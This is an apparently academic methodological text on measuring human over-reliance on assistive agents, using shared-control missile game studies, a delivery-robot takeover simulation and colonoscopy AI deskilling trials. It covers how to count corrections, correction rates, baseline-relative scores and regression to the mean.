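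The share of rejected movements depends heavily on the rule for blocking them. One rule allowed any movement that later movements could still correct. Another allowed only movements that roughly agreed with the software's own solution, and it blocked people more often. The robot also intervened less with highly skilled users. A high rejected share may therefore mean that the person is a beginner or that the software is strict.

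Reliance can also mean that the person has stopped being careful because the system will catch any mistake. A participant in the maze study by Chaubey and colleagues described something like this: "With assistive system, I tend to choose more aggressive (and shorter) route." People in that study had to keep steering with or without assistance, so their reliance would hardly affect how much input they gave, but it would affect how much the controller had to change that input. In a test of the controller on a real robot arm, the researchers measured this change as the typical gap between the user's command and the command the robot carried out. The gap was close to zero when the arm was well lined up with a passage, and it grew when the controller had to prevent a collision or limit the speed.

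A researcher could separate carelessness from lack of skill by running the same software during the unaided session and having it record the corrections it would have made, without making them. If a person's commands need more correction when the assistance is on than when it is only recording, they are probably taking less care and relying on the software to make up for it.

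## Counting corrections

Manual control time doesn't show how often a player intervenes, so a researcher also has to count the corrections. Two players might each steer for ten seconds in a round, one by taking the crosshair once and aiming at several missiles in a row, and the other by nudging it twenty times for half a second each.

### From a log to a count

A correction lasts from when the person takes control until they give it back, but a log contains only inputs, such as stick movements and key presses. Grouping these inputs into corrections requires rules, and the count can depend heavily on them. Daronnat counted takeovers in the missile game, but the methods chapter of the thesis gives no rule for where one correction ends and the next begins.

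The start of a correction is the easiest part to identify. In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022), the player's input takes priority over the agent's, so a correction starts as soon as the player moves the crosshair. Under blended control nobody takes over, and the nearest equivalent to a correction is a period when the person's input opposes the machine's.

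Very short inputs may be accidents. A thumb resting on an analogue stick can move it slightly, and people brush against keys. To find a sensible minimum length, a researcher can ask a few people to hold the controls while only watching the agent, and check how long the recorded inputs last.

A correction ends when control returns to the assistant. In some systems this happens when the person lets go. In others the person has to press a button, and someone who forgets will seem to be making a very long correction. If the round finishes before control returns, the correction should still count, but its full length is unknown.

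When inputs come close together, it can be unclear how many corrections to count. Suppose a player moves the crosshair from 10.0 to 10.4 seconds, from 10.7 to 11.2, from 11.6 to 12.0 and from 30.0 to 38.0. The first three inputs could be three decisions, or one decision followed by small adjustments to the aim.

| Rule | Corrections | Total length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every input | 4 | 9.3 s | 2.3 s |
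| Merge inputs less than 0.35 s apart | 3 | 9.6 s | 3.2 s |
| Merge inputs less than 0.5 s apart | 2 | 10.0 s | 5.0 s |

The merging rule halves the count but adds only 0.7 seconds (8%) to the total length. The added time is the two gaps when the player wasn't steering, so manual control time should come from the unmerged inputs.

The order of merging and removing short inputs also affects the count. With a minimum length of 0.6 seconds, removing short inputs first would leave only the long correction at 30 seconds. Merging first also keeps the three quick nudges, as one correction of 2 seconds. Merging first is usually better, because several taps in a row are unlikely to be an accident.

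No single gap is right for every study, but the unaided session can help researchers choose one. People pause while aiming at a single missile even when there is no agent to hand back to, so a pause of that length probably isn't a decision to hand back. If the log includes the targets, a researcher can also merge only inputs aimed at the same missile, so that movements towards different missiles count as separate corrections however short the gap. It's best to choose the rule before comparing conditions and to report the count under one or two alternatives as well.

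Without merging, the count can also depend on the input device. In the missile game, the same correction might take an online player five taps on the arrow keys and a lab player one push of an analogue stick.

### Fewer takeovers can mean more human control

Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, studied a delivery robot that drives on pavements while a remote operator watches through its camera. The operator can drive it with a joystick or send an instruction by typing a few words, drawing a path on the video or setting an arrow for speed and direction. The researchers report three figures:

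- the *human operation ratio*, which is the share of time under human control
- the *takeover frequency*, which is the number of takeovers divided by the total time
- the *operation frequency*, which is the number of human actions divided by the total time.

No operator took part in the main comparison. Software worked through 29 recorded scenarios in steps of a fifth of a second and decided at each step whether a person would have had to take over. It called for a takeover if the robot's planned path overlapped too much with obstacles, or if an AI model that can read images judged that the plan departed from what the human driver had done in the recording. The researchers then assumed a fixed length for every full takeover and repeated the calculation with other lengths. These are the results for the version without instructions, with the frequencies converted to takeovers per minute:

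| Assumed length of a takeover | Takeovers per minute | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (one step) | 17.9 | 6.0% |
| 1 s | 9.1 | 14.9% |
| 2 s | 7.0 | 22.4% |
| 3 s | 5.9 | 28.0% |

The number of takeovers falls by two thirds while the time under human control more than quadruples. Ma and colleagues explain that a longer takeover covers later moments when the software would have called for another one. The robot is no better in the bottom row than in the top row. People were doing much more of the driving, but a researcher who saw only the takeover frequency might conclude that they were relying on the robot more.

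The operation frequency adds no information to this comparison, because in every row of the detailed results it is five times the human operation ratio, apart from rounding. The simulation runs five steps per second and counts each step under human control as one action. With real operators the two measures might not be proportional, since someone can hold a joystick still for several seconds.

The two frequencies are also easy to confuse. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of more than 44% in the frequency of takeovers. But in the detailed results for two-second takeovers, the operation frequency fell by 44% when the operator could send text instructions, from 1.122 to 0.624 actions per second, while the takeover frequency rose from 0.116 to 0.170 per second. The average takeover shrank from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds, presumably because an instruction counts as a takeover but occupies the operator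 only briefly. So the instructions saved the operator time, but with more interruptions.

### The correction rate

A raw count of corrections is hard to compare between people who had different opportunities to correct. The correction rate divides the count by the time during which a correction was possible, or by the number of agent actions that could have been corrected.

Corrections per minute should be calculated over the time the agent was steering, because a person who already has control can't take it again. If two players each make 10 corrections in a 120-second round, but one steers for a total of 20 seconds and the other for 80, the agent steers for 100 seconds with the first player and 40 with the second, assuming either the player or the agent is always steering. The rates are then 6 and 15 corrections per minute.

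The correction rate can't replace control time, though. A player who takes over after 2 seconds and never hands back control makes one correction, the same number as someone who leaves nearly everything to the agent. The first player's rate is 30 per minute, which is just as misleading because it is based on only 2 seconds of data.

Dividing corrections by agent actions works better when the agent's pace varies. In the missile game, an agent that handles 90 missiles in a round gives the player more to disagree with than one that handles 22, so the measure could be corrections per missile the agent aimed at. Dividing by agent errors measures only how often the person stepped in when something was wrong, and it requires a record of every error.

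For vehicles, corrections can also be counted per unit of distance. In a pilot on real pavements, covering 16 routes and about 2.8 km, Ma and colleagues report 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres and human control for 1.73% of the time. These figures are difficult to reconcile. At 1 metre per second, the robot would take 100 seconds to cover 100 metres, so 1.73 seconds of human control would be divided among 17 interventions, or about a tenth of a second each. The intervention figure may count individual steps or use a different unit of distance. Dividing total control time by the number of corrections quickly catches such problems.

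To compare conditions, a researcher can use a regression model for counts that takes the unequal opportunities into account:

log(*expected corrections*) = log(*exposure*) + *b*₀ + *b*₁ · *condition*

*Exposure* is the chosen denominator, and *condition* is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. The model fixes the coefficient of log(*exposure*) at 1, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected count. The exponential of *b*₁ is the second agent's correction rate divided by the first's. If a player corrects the first agent 6 times in 60 seconds and the second 9 times in 120 seconds, the ratio is (9/120) / (6/60), or 0.75. The second agent received more corrections, but its correction rate was 25% lower.

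The simplest model of this kind, the Poisson model, assumes that the variance of the counts equals their average. Corrections usually vary more than that, because some people intervene constantly and others hardly at all. In one group of Daronnat's fourth experiment, players averaged 8.72 corrections with a margin of 0.84. If that margin is a standard error over 60 rounds, the variance is about 42, nearly five times the average. Under a Poisson model, the standard error would be only 0.38, which would make chance differences look real. A negative binomial model is safer because it estimates the extra variance from the data. Because each person plays several rounds, the model should also include a separate baseline rate for each person.

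### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The number of corrections and manual control time gave conflicting results in Daronnat's second experiment, in which 24 people played with four agents. Three of the agents had faults based on a classification that Marinaccio and colleagues adapted from research on human error. Zeta made *slips* (badly executed actions) by aiming wildly, Epsilon had *lapses* (missing actions) in which it stopped moving, and Delta made *mistakes* (bad plans) by wavering between targets without reaching any. Gamma, the baseline agent, had only its usual small scatter.

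Each faulty agent failed for half of one easy round and half of one hard round. The session had four rounds, so failures took up a quarter of it. In simulated games, Daronnat found no significant difference in hit rate between the faulty agents.

| Agent | Failure | Control time | Missiles hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | None | 10.40 s | 89% |
| Epsilon | Stops moving | 13.15 s | 87% |
| Zeta | Aims wildly | 13.44 s | 86% |
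| Delta | Wavers between targets | 15.25 s | 85% |
| No agent | | 24.88 s | 79% |

The thesis describes the correction counts but doesn't tabulate them. It reports that players corrected Zeta most often, and significantly more often than Epsilon. They corrected Epsilon less often than Gamma, but for longer in total. By count, players therefore relied more on Epsilon, which sometimes stopped working, than on Gamma, which never did, but by control time they relied on Epsilon less.

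The two measures also give different results for which fault did the most damage. The abstract of the published paper by Daronnat and colleagues describes slips as more harmful to reliance than mistakes, which fits the counts. The control times suggest the opposite, since players steered longest with Delta. The thesis reports a p-value below 0.0001 for Delta against Zeta, but the t-value beside it, 2.22, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03 or 0.04 before any correction for multiple comparisons, so the difference in control time is less certain than it looks.

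Daronnat suggests that players corrected Epsilon less often but for longer because its failures were easy to spot and fix. The players' written comments support the claim that the failures were easy to spot. Players often remarked that Epsilon "sometimes stops", and three people who sorted the comments by type of error agreed moderately well on lapses and mistakes but much less on slips. Zeta's wild aim may have looked like worse-than-usual inaccuracy, so players might have kept correcting single shots instead of taking over for good.

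However, a stopped agent forces manual control, and it is possible to estimate how much this alone would add. Suppose players steered as they did alone for the quarter of the session when the agent was failing, and as they did with Gamma for the rest:

0.25 × 24.88 + 0.75 × 10.40 = 14.0 seconds

Players steered for 13.15 seconds with Epsilon, slightly less than the estimate. The longer control time is therefore not evidence that people became less willing to leave the aiming to Epsilon while it was working. Zeta's 13.44 seconds is also below the estimate, and only Delta's 15.25 seconds is above it. Players may have had to undo Delta's wavering, or they may have stayed wary after it recovered. The estimate is rough, partly because the unaided session came first, when players had practised least.

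Forced control could explain Epsilon's low count too. If players correct a working agent 8 times a minute, Gamma, which works for the whole session, receives 8 corrections per round. Epsilon works for three quarters of the session and receives 6, plus an average of half a correction per round if players make one long takeover per failure. Epsilon's count is lower even though players treat both agents the same way while they are working. As with control time, a researcher should therefore treat the failure periods separately and exclude them from both the correction count and the exposure time.

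### The average length of a correction

Dividing manual control time by the number of corrections gives the average length of a correction, provided that both figures cover the same period. Both figures are available for Daronnat's fourth experiment, but each session contained two 120-second rounds, so readers first need to check whether the figures are per round or per session.

The thesis defines control time per round, and its statistical tests are consistent with this. A Mann–Whitney test compares every record in one group with every record in the other, and its test statistic can't exceed the number of pairs. Two groups of 30 people with one record each make 900 pairs, but the thesis reports values above 2,000. The tests must have used more than one record per person, which fits one record per round. The correction counts are in the same tables as the control times, so they are probably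 also averages per round. If they were totals per session, all the lengths below would double, but their order would stay the same.

| Session with the aiming agent | Corrections | Control time | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visual aid | 11.12 | 22.42 s | 2.0 s |
| Shapes marking threats | 12.87 | 23.81 s | 1.9 s |
| Numbers ranking the targets | 8.72 | 19.61 s | 2.2 s |

With numbers on the targets, players made 22% fewer corrections than with no visual aid, but their control time fell by only 13%, so the average correction lasted slightly longer. Players may have been reassured by the numbers that the agent would get to a missile soon, and so no longer took over just to reach it first. The figures for no visual aid combine the group that later saw shapes with the group that later saw numbers, so some of the difference may come from the people in each group.

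The correction count and the control time also ranked two other groups differently. Players who saw squares showing each target's priority made 11.57 corrections and steered for 23.78 seconds. Those who saw the missiles' paths made more corrections (12.92) but steered for less time (22.73 seconds). Both differences are small compared with their margins of error, so they could easily be due to chance.

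For a third pair of groups, the thesis labels the count "User Switch" instead of "User Correction". The two labels probably mean the same thing. If "User Switch" counted both taking control and giving it back, the figures would be about twice as high as in the other groups, but they are between 8.75 and 9.10.

Averaging the length of all corrections together gives more weight to people who correct often. If one player makes 20 corrections of 1 second and another makes 2 of 10 seconds, the average is 1.8 seconds, although the players' own averages are 1 and 10. With individual logs, it's better to report each person's median correction length, along with the number of people who made no corrections and so have no median.

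The order of sessions is fully randomised in the thesis, but in the published paper the unaided session always comes first and only the other three rotate. This difference doesn't affect the counts, which come from sessions with the agent. But if the paper is right, the unaided baseline has the same practice problem as in the first two experiments.

### Errors and preferences

People also override an agent that is doing nothing wrong. A player might prefer to clear the left side of the screen first, or enjoy aiming. Counting these takeovers as corrections makes a player look more watchful than they are.

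The fourth missile experiment is well suited to separating error corrections from preferences. About 30% of the missiles were not heading for a city, and the agent erred by aiming at these harmless missiles or ignoring dangerous ones. If the agent was heading for a harmless missile when the player took over, the player corrected an error. If the agent was heading for a dangerous missile and the player chose another dangerous one, the player was expressing a preference, unless there was no time to hit both.

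When the errors are in the aim, a researcher can calculate whether a shot at the point the agent was moving towards would have hit. If the calculation used the crosshair's current position instead, even a correct aim would look wrong until the crosshair arrived. For tasks without a clear right answer, the researcher can replay some takeovers to the person afterwards and ask why they stepped in.

Simulated takeovers can leave out operators' preferences entirely. In the delivery robot study, Ma and colleagues told the AI judge to accept minor deviations from the recorded path as long as the overall direction matched. A real operator might take over because the robot passed a pedestrian on the left instead of the right, so interventions could be more frequent in practice than the simulation suggests.

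Once the corrections are sorted, those made on errors should be divided by the number of errors, and those made on sound actions by the number of sound actions. Suppose the agent aims at 50 missiles and gets 10 of them wrong, and the player makes 12 corrections, 5 of them on errors. The player caught 5 of 10 errors, or 50%, and overrode 7 of 40 sound actions, or 18%. Half of the errors went uncorrected, even though the total of 12 corrections exceeds the number of errors and could suggest a very alert player. If the two percentages had been about equal, the player's corrections would have had little to do with whether the agent was wrong.

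## Scoring performance against the unaided baseline

A player who misses half of the agent's errors may still protect the cities better with the agent than alone. A researcher can check this by comparing the player's results with and without the agent, but the answer can depend on which score the researcher uses.

### Precision, recall and F1

Daronnat and colleagues score the missile game in three ways:

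*recall* = missiles destroyed / missiles that appeared

*precision* = missiles destroyed / shots fired

*F1* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*)

High recall means that few missiles reached the cities, and high precision means that the player wasted few shots. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the lower one. Putting the definitions into the formula gives a simpler version:

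*F1* = 2 × missiles destroyed / (shots fired + missiles that appeared)

If a player fires 120 shots at 100 missiles and destroys 60, recall is 0.60 and precision is 0.50. F1 is 120/(120 + 60 + 40), or 0.55, where 60 is the number of wasted shots and 40 is the number of missiles that got through. F1 therefore gives both errors equal weight, although a missile that gets through is worse than a wasted shot when the player's job is to defend cities.

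These are the average scores from the first experiment:

| Session | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Alpha (hits 70%, predictable) | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Gamma (hits 70%, unpredictable) | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Beta (hits 30%, predictable) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Delta (hits 30%, unpredictable) | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Epsilon (no errors) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

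Gamma improved recall by 0.08, lowered precision by 0.04 and left F1 unchanged. Daronnat and colleagues write that players were more precise with Gamma than alone, but their results table shows lower precision with Gamma. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of shots per missile, which was about 1.1 when players worked alone and 1.4 with Gamma. Players may have fired more because they spent less time aiming.

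### Difference, ratio and headroom

The relative performance score, as Daronnat calculates it, is a plain difference. For recall with Alpha it is 0.82 − 0.64, or +0.18. The same two numbers also give a ratio (0.82 / 0.64 = 1.28) and a share of the remaining headroom:

*share of headroom* = (*result with agent* − *result alone*) / (1 − *result alone*)

This is 0.18 / 0.36, so players with Alpha made half of the improvement that was still possible. The three versions can rank people differently, as two invented players show:

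| | Alone | With agent | Difference | Ratio | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with Alpha | 0.64 | 0.82 | +0.18 | 1.28 | 50% |
| Weak player | 0.30 | 0.48 | +0.18 | 1.60 | 26% |
| Strong player | 0.80 | 0.98 | +0.18 | 1.23 | 90% |

The weak player gained most as a ratio of the unaided score, but the strong player gained most as a share of the room left for improvement. The ratio also depends on whether the researcher counts hits or misses. Alpha's result can be reported as "28% more hits" or "half as many misses", and the second makes the same improvement sound much larger.

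The share of headroom magnifies small changes when the baseline is near 1. A player who slips from 0.95 to 0.90 scores −100%, while one who slips from 0.50 to 0.45 scores −10%. The measure is also calculated as if a perfect result were possible. Players reached only 0.98 with the errorless Epsilon, and the true ceiling may be lower in hard rounds, when a new missile appears every second.

The plain difference is the best main figure for most studies because the average of the participants' differences equals the difference between the averages, which isn't true of the other two. Researchers should report both raw scores next to whichever version they use.

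### Comparing the pair with the agent alone

The relative performance score compares the person and agent working together with the person working alone. Researchers often leave out the comparison with the agent working alone, although they need it to see what the person contributed.

| Agent | Agent alone | Pair | Pair minus person alone (0.64) | Pair minus the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
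| Alpha | about 0.70 | 0.82 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Gamma | about 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Beta | about 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Delta | about 0.30 | 0.58 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Players and Alpha together did better than either could alone, so the players must have added something. Alpha always missed in the same direction, which players could learn to compensate for.

With Gamma, the pair scored only 0.02 higher than the agent alone, even though players steered for more than 10 seconds a round. Their good corrections and their needless ones may have cancelled out. The difference is also too small to rely on, because the agent's solo score comes from simulated games in which a program decided when to fire.

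With Beta and Delta, players doubled the recall that the agents achieved alone but fell slightly below their own unaided recall. Only Delta's shortfall is statistically significant. Both agents probably reduced recall by more than this comparison suggests, since players had had more practice by then than in the unaided session. Over-reliance may be the cause, but the agents also kept pulling the crosshair away, which would hurt even a player who never accepted their aim.

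Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, make both comparisons and add an upper limit. They asked 132 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, with AI suggestions for 192 images and without them for 64. Each person worked with one of three classifiers, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. The researchers used the classifier's accuracy as the score for someone who always accepts its answer. For the upper limit, they counted an image as correct if either the person or the classifier got it right.

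People improved with all three classifiers and came close to the upper limit. With the weakest, they were clearly more accurate than the classifier alone, and the researchers conclude that people showed no automation bias. That is a lenient test, because people who reject some of the classifier's wrong answers can beat it while still accepting many others. The gap between their performance and the upper limit is more informative about over-reliance, though it also includes cases where people rejected a correct suggestion.

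The same limit gives a rough target for the missile game. If the player's misses and the agent's are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them would hit a given missile is

1 − (1 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.89

The pair reached 0.82 with Alpha and 0.72 with Gamma. For the weaker agents the target is 0.75, and the pairs reached about 0.60. These targets are less strict than in the photograph task. Fast missiles are hard for both partners, which lowers the score a pair can actually reach. But adjusting a nearly correct aim takes less time than aiming from scratch, so a pair could hit missiles that neither partner would have hit alone.

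A player can have a positive score and still over-rely on the assistant. An average player who left all the aiming to Gamma would destroy about 6 more missiles in 100 than when playing alone. But Gamma would miss 30, and at their usual hit rate the player could have destroyed up to 19 of those.

### When the sign depends on the metric

In the fourth experiment, about 30% of the missiles were harmless, so destroying everything was no longer the ideal. Daronnat redefined the scores accordingly:

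*threat recall* = threatening missiles destroyed / threatening missiles that appeared

*threat precision* = threatening missiles destroyed / all missiles destroyed

Threat precision ignores shots that hit nothing. It falls only when players destroy a larger share of harmless missiles.

In the first pair of groups, the aiming agent raised threat recall from 0.71 to 0.85 (+0.14) and lowered threat precision from 0.89 to 0.82 (−0.07). Recall also rose and precision also fell in the other two pairs, by 0.23 and 0.05 in one and by 0.19 and 0.03 in the other. Ordinary precision, which counts shots, rose from 0.64 to 0.74 in the first pair, so a researcher could truthfully report that the agent made players more precise or less precise, depending on the measure.

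Each session contained 85 threats and 36 harmless missiles. The scores correspond to players destroying about 60 threats and 7.5 harmless missiles on their own, and about 72 threats and 16 harmless missiles with the agent. The agent was therefore worth having unless destroying a harmless missile is more than about 1.4 times as bad as letting a threat through. The F1 score for threats rose from 0.78 to 0.83, but F1 weights the two kinds of error in a fixed way that may not match how serious they are in a real task.

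The agent sometimes aimed at harmless missiles by design, and threat precision may have fallen because players followed these false alarms. An unaided player has to choose a target before aiming, so they have a reason to check where the missile is going. When the agent has already aimed, the player only has to fire.

A less worrying explanation is that players who spent less time aiming may have used the spare time to shoot at whatever remained on the screen. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher can check whether the agent or the player was steering just before each harmless missile exploded. False alarms are the more likely cause if harmless missiles make up a much larger share of the hits when the agent was aiming than when the player was aiming in the same session.

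The main metric is best named before the study and should match the goal players were given. The other metrics are still worth reporting, because a gain in one and a loss in another may be the only visible sign of over-reliance.

### Why weak players seem to gain most

Daronnat and colleagues report that players who did poorly alone benefited most from the reliable agents. Such claims are common, and they partly result from how the gain is calculated. The gain is the score with the agent minus the baseline, so anything that lowers the baseline raises the gain.

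Let *X* be a player's unaided score and *Y* their score with the agent. Suppose that both have the same standard deviation *s* across players and that their correlation is *r*. The covariance of the gain with the baseline is

cov(*Y* − *X*, *X*) = cov(*Y*, *X*) − var(*X*) = *rs*² − *s*² = −(1 − *r*)*s*²

and the variance of the gain is

var(*Y* − *X*) = *s*² + *s*² − 2*rs*² = 2(1 − *r*)*s*²

A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

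corr(*Y* − *X*, *X*) = −(1 − *r*)*s*² / (*s* × *s*√(2(1 − *r*))) = −√((1 − *r*) / 2)

The correlation between gain and baseline is −0.5 when *r* = 0.5 and still −0.32 when *r* = 0.8. A plot of gain against baseline would therefore slope downwards even if the agent gave weak players no special help.

Luck is one source of this pattern, because some people with low baselines had a bad session and would have scored higher the next time with or without an agent. It was probably a small factor in the first experiment. If the margin of 0.03 on the unaided recall is a standard error over 30 players, their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.16. A single player's score over 157 missiles has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance hits and misses would account for only about 6% of the variance.

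Practice could also explain why weak players gained most, because beginners may have had the most to learn after the unaided session. A third possible explanation is levelling. If everyone leaves all the aiming to an agent that hits 70%, everyone scores about 0.70. Someone who hits 40% alone then gains 0.30, and someone who hits 80% alone loses 0.10. The weak player gains more without using the agent more skilfully, and the strong player's loss is over-reliance. Larger gains among weak players can therefore occur because strong players took over less often than they should have.

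In the fourth experiment, differences in baseline distorted the comparison between groups. One visual aid marked the missiles that the agent considered threats with red triangles and the rest with green shapes. With this aid and the aiming agent together, players' threat precision fell by 0.10 from their baseline, and Daronnat found that this group did significantly worse on relative threat precision than all five others. But its actual threat precision in that session was 0.83, the highest of the six. Adding the 0.10 back gives a baseline of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for the group that saw numbers on the targets, so the group that saw shapes had more room to fall.

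Several remedies are available:

- **Split the unaided session.** Use the odd-numbered missiles to sort players into weak and strong, and the even-numbered ones to calculate their gains. Bad luck in one half then no longer inflates the gain measured from the other.
- **Plot the gain against the average of the two scores.** The covariance of *Y* − *X* with (*X* + *Y*)/2 is (var(*Y*) − var(*X*))/2, which is zero when the spreads are equal. A downward slope that remains means that scores are closer together with the agent, which is what levelling would produce.
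- **Let a control group play alone twice.** Their gains show how much of the pattern comes from luck and practice without any agent.
- **Model the score with the agent instead of the gain.** With the baseline as a predictor, a regression compares groups as if they had started at the same level. It should include an interaction term if the agent may help weak and strong players differently.

Only the control group deals with practice, so the other remedies work best alongside it or with a counterbalanced order.

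### When the baseline itself moves

Over weeks or months of working with an agent, people may lose some of the skill that the unaided score measures, so that score may not be the fixed reference point assumed so far. Suppose a pair keeps hitting 82% of missiles while the player's unaided recall drops from 0.64 to 0.54. The relative performance score rises from +0.18 to +0.28, even though the pair protects the cities no better than before.

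The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The problem with the baseline is the same as in shared control, even though the software doesn't steer the camera.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

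| Period | AI | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than the later unaided baseline (22.4%) and 3.1 points lower than the earlier one (28.4%). The first difference is not statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and neither is the second after adjustment. The fall in unaided detection between the two baselines is significant (p = 0.0089), and it remained so after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

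Budzyń and colleagues argue that if doctors in earlier trials were already used to AI, their results without it may have been unusually poor, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had used it before.

Critics have offered other explanations for the fall in detection rate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a pause in Poland's screening programme, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. The mix of patients may therefore have changed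 too. Zhou adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects what they find. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time.

Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues argue that an unrelated drift in skill is unlikely because experienced doctors don't change much in so short a time, but that argument applies equally to rapid skill loss. A doctor who searches less carefully on days without AI would produce the same results and could recover quickly.

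Detection fell more at centres with higher baselines. It fell by 12.1 percentage points at the centre that started at 39.7%, by 8.4 at the one that started at 29.4%, and by less at the two that started near 22%. The researchers acknowledge that regression to the mean may be responsible, which is the weak-player problem in reverse. That would explain why detection fell most at the best centres, but not why it fell at all four.

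Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, object to the word "deskilling". They prefer "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the software does reliably and give more attention to other things, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. If so, one would hope for results with AI to exceed the old unaided level. In the Polish data they did not, although adenoma detection would not capture every such benefit. The letter's advice to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators is sound either way. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

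### Follow-up studies

In a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
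|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own trial had stopped. A decline that disappears once people stop using AI would fit both studies, and would suggest a change of habit more than a loss of ability.

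The trial can't rule out a decline, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Because every doctor went through the phases in the same order, ordinary learning could also have masked some loss.

By contrast, the inexperienced doctors' baseline appeared to rise, though most of the change probably reflects who did the examinations. AI appears to add 7.6 points compared with the first phase but only 3.2 compared with the last. The three doctors who did few examinations in the last phase had found polyps less often than the group average before AI, and the difference between the two phases nearly disappears once the model accounts for differences between doctors.

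A longer study, by Okumura and colleagues at a single Japanese centre, also provides evidence against deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports that unaided adenoma detection did not decline over three years, and that doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. Regression to the mean can't explain their improvement, because it would have lowered their rates. But they may have improved through three more years of practice, and the research team included developers of the software.

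The choice of metric also affects the comparison. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that without AI, doctors found larger adenomas more often and invasive cancers more than twice as often. It suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Since this was not a randomised trial, the patients examined without AI might also have had more cancers to find, even though the groups were well matched on recorded characteristics.

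In a long study of shared control, the right baseline depends on the question. To learn whether the agent helps people as they are now, a researcher should compare their aided score with their current unaided score, but judging whether introducing the agent was a good idea requires an estimate of how well they would be doing if they had never used it. The first unaided session only approximates this, because people might have improved with practice. A control group that keeps working without the agent gives a better estimate, and regular unaided sessions for everyone show whether the two groups' scores diverge. Estimating the baseline from unaided sessions at the start and end is a reasonable correction for practice within an hour, but in a long study it would hide any decline the agent had caused, because that decline would also lower the baseline.

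## Testing whether the reliance is excessive

A careful user and a careless one can have the same manual control time, number of corrections and relative performance score. These measures don't show whether the person or the agent would have done better at each moment the person could have stepped in.

Ada and Ben, two invented users, each work with an agent that aims at 100 targets, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. Both correct it 20 times, for 1.5 seconds each time, and hit the target whenever they take over. Ada corrects 18 wrong aims and 2 correct ones, while Ben corrects 4 wrong aims and 16 correct ones. A hit scores 1 point, and each correction subtracts 0.25 points because it takes attention away from other things.

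| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 20 | 20 |
| Manual control time | 30 s | 30 s |
| Score with the agent | 93 | 79 |
| Score alone | 78 | 64 |
| Relative performance score | +15 | +15 |
| Missed errors | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Needless corrections | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 3.2 | 0 |

Ben scores lower than Ada both with the agent and alone, so the relative performance score doesn't distinguish them. Only the last three rows show that Ben let four in five errors through.

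### The rule, and what the person could see

Leaving the agent alone is over-reliance when

*chance that the agent succeeds* < *chance that the person succeeds* − *cost of stepping in*

with all three measured at that moment and in the same units. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of hitting a fast missile and the player has a 64% chance. If stepping in costs a tenth of a hit, because another missile may get through meanwhile, the player's side comes to 0.54 and they should take over. If it costs a quarter of a hit, it comes to 0.39 and they are right to leave the agent alone.

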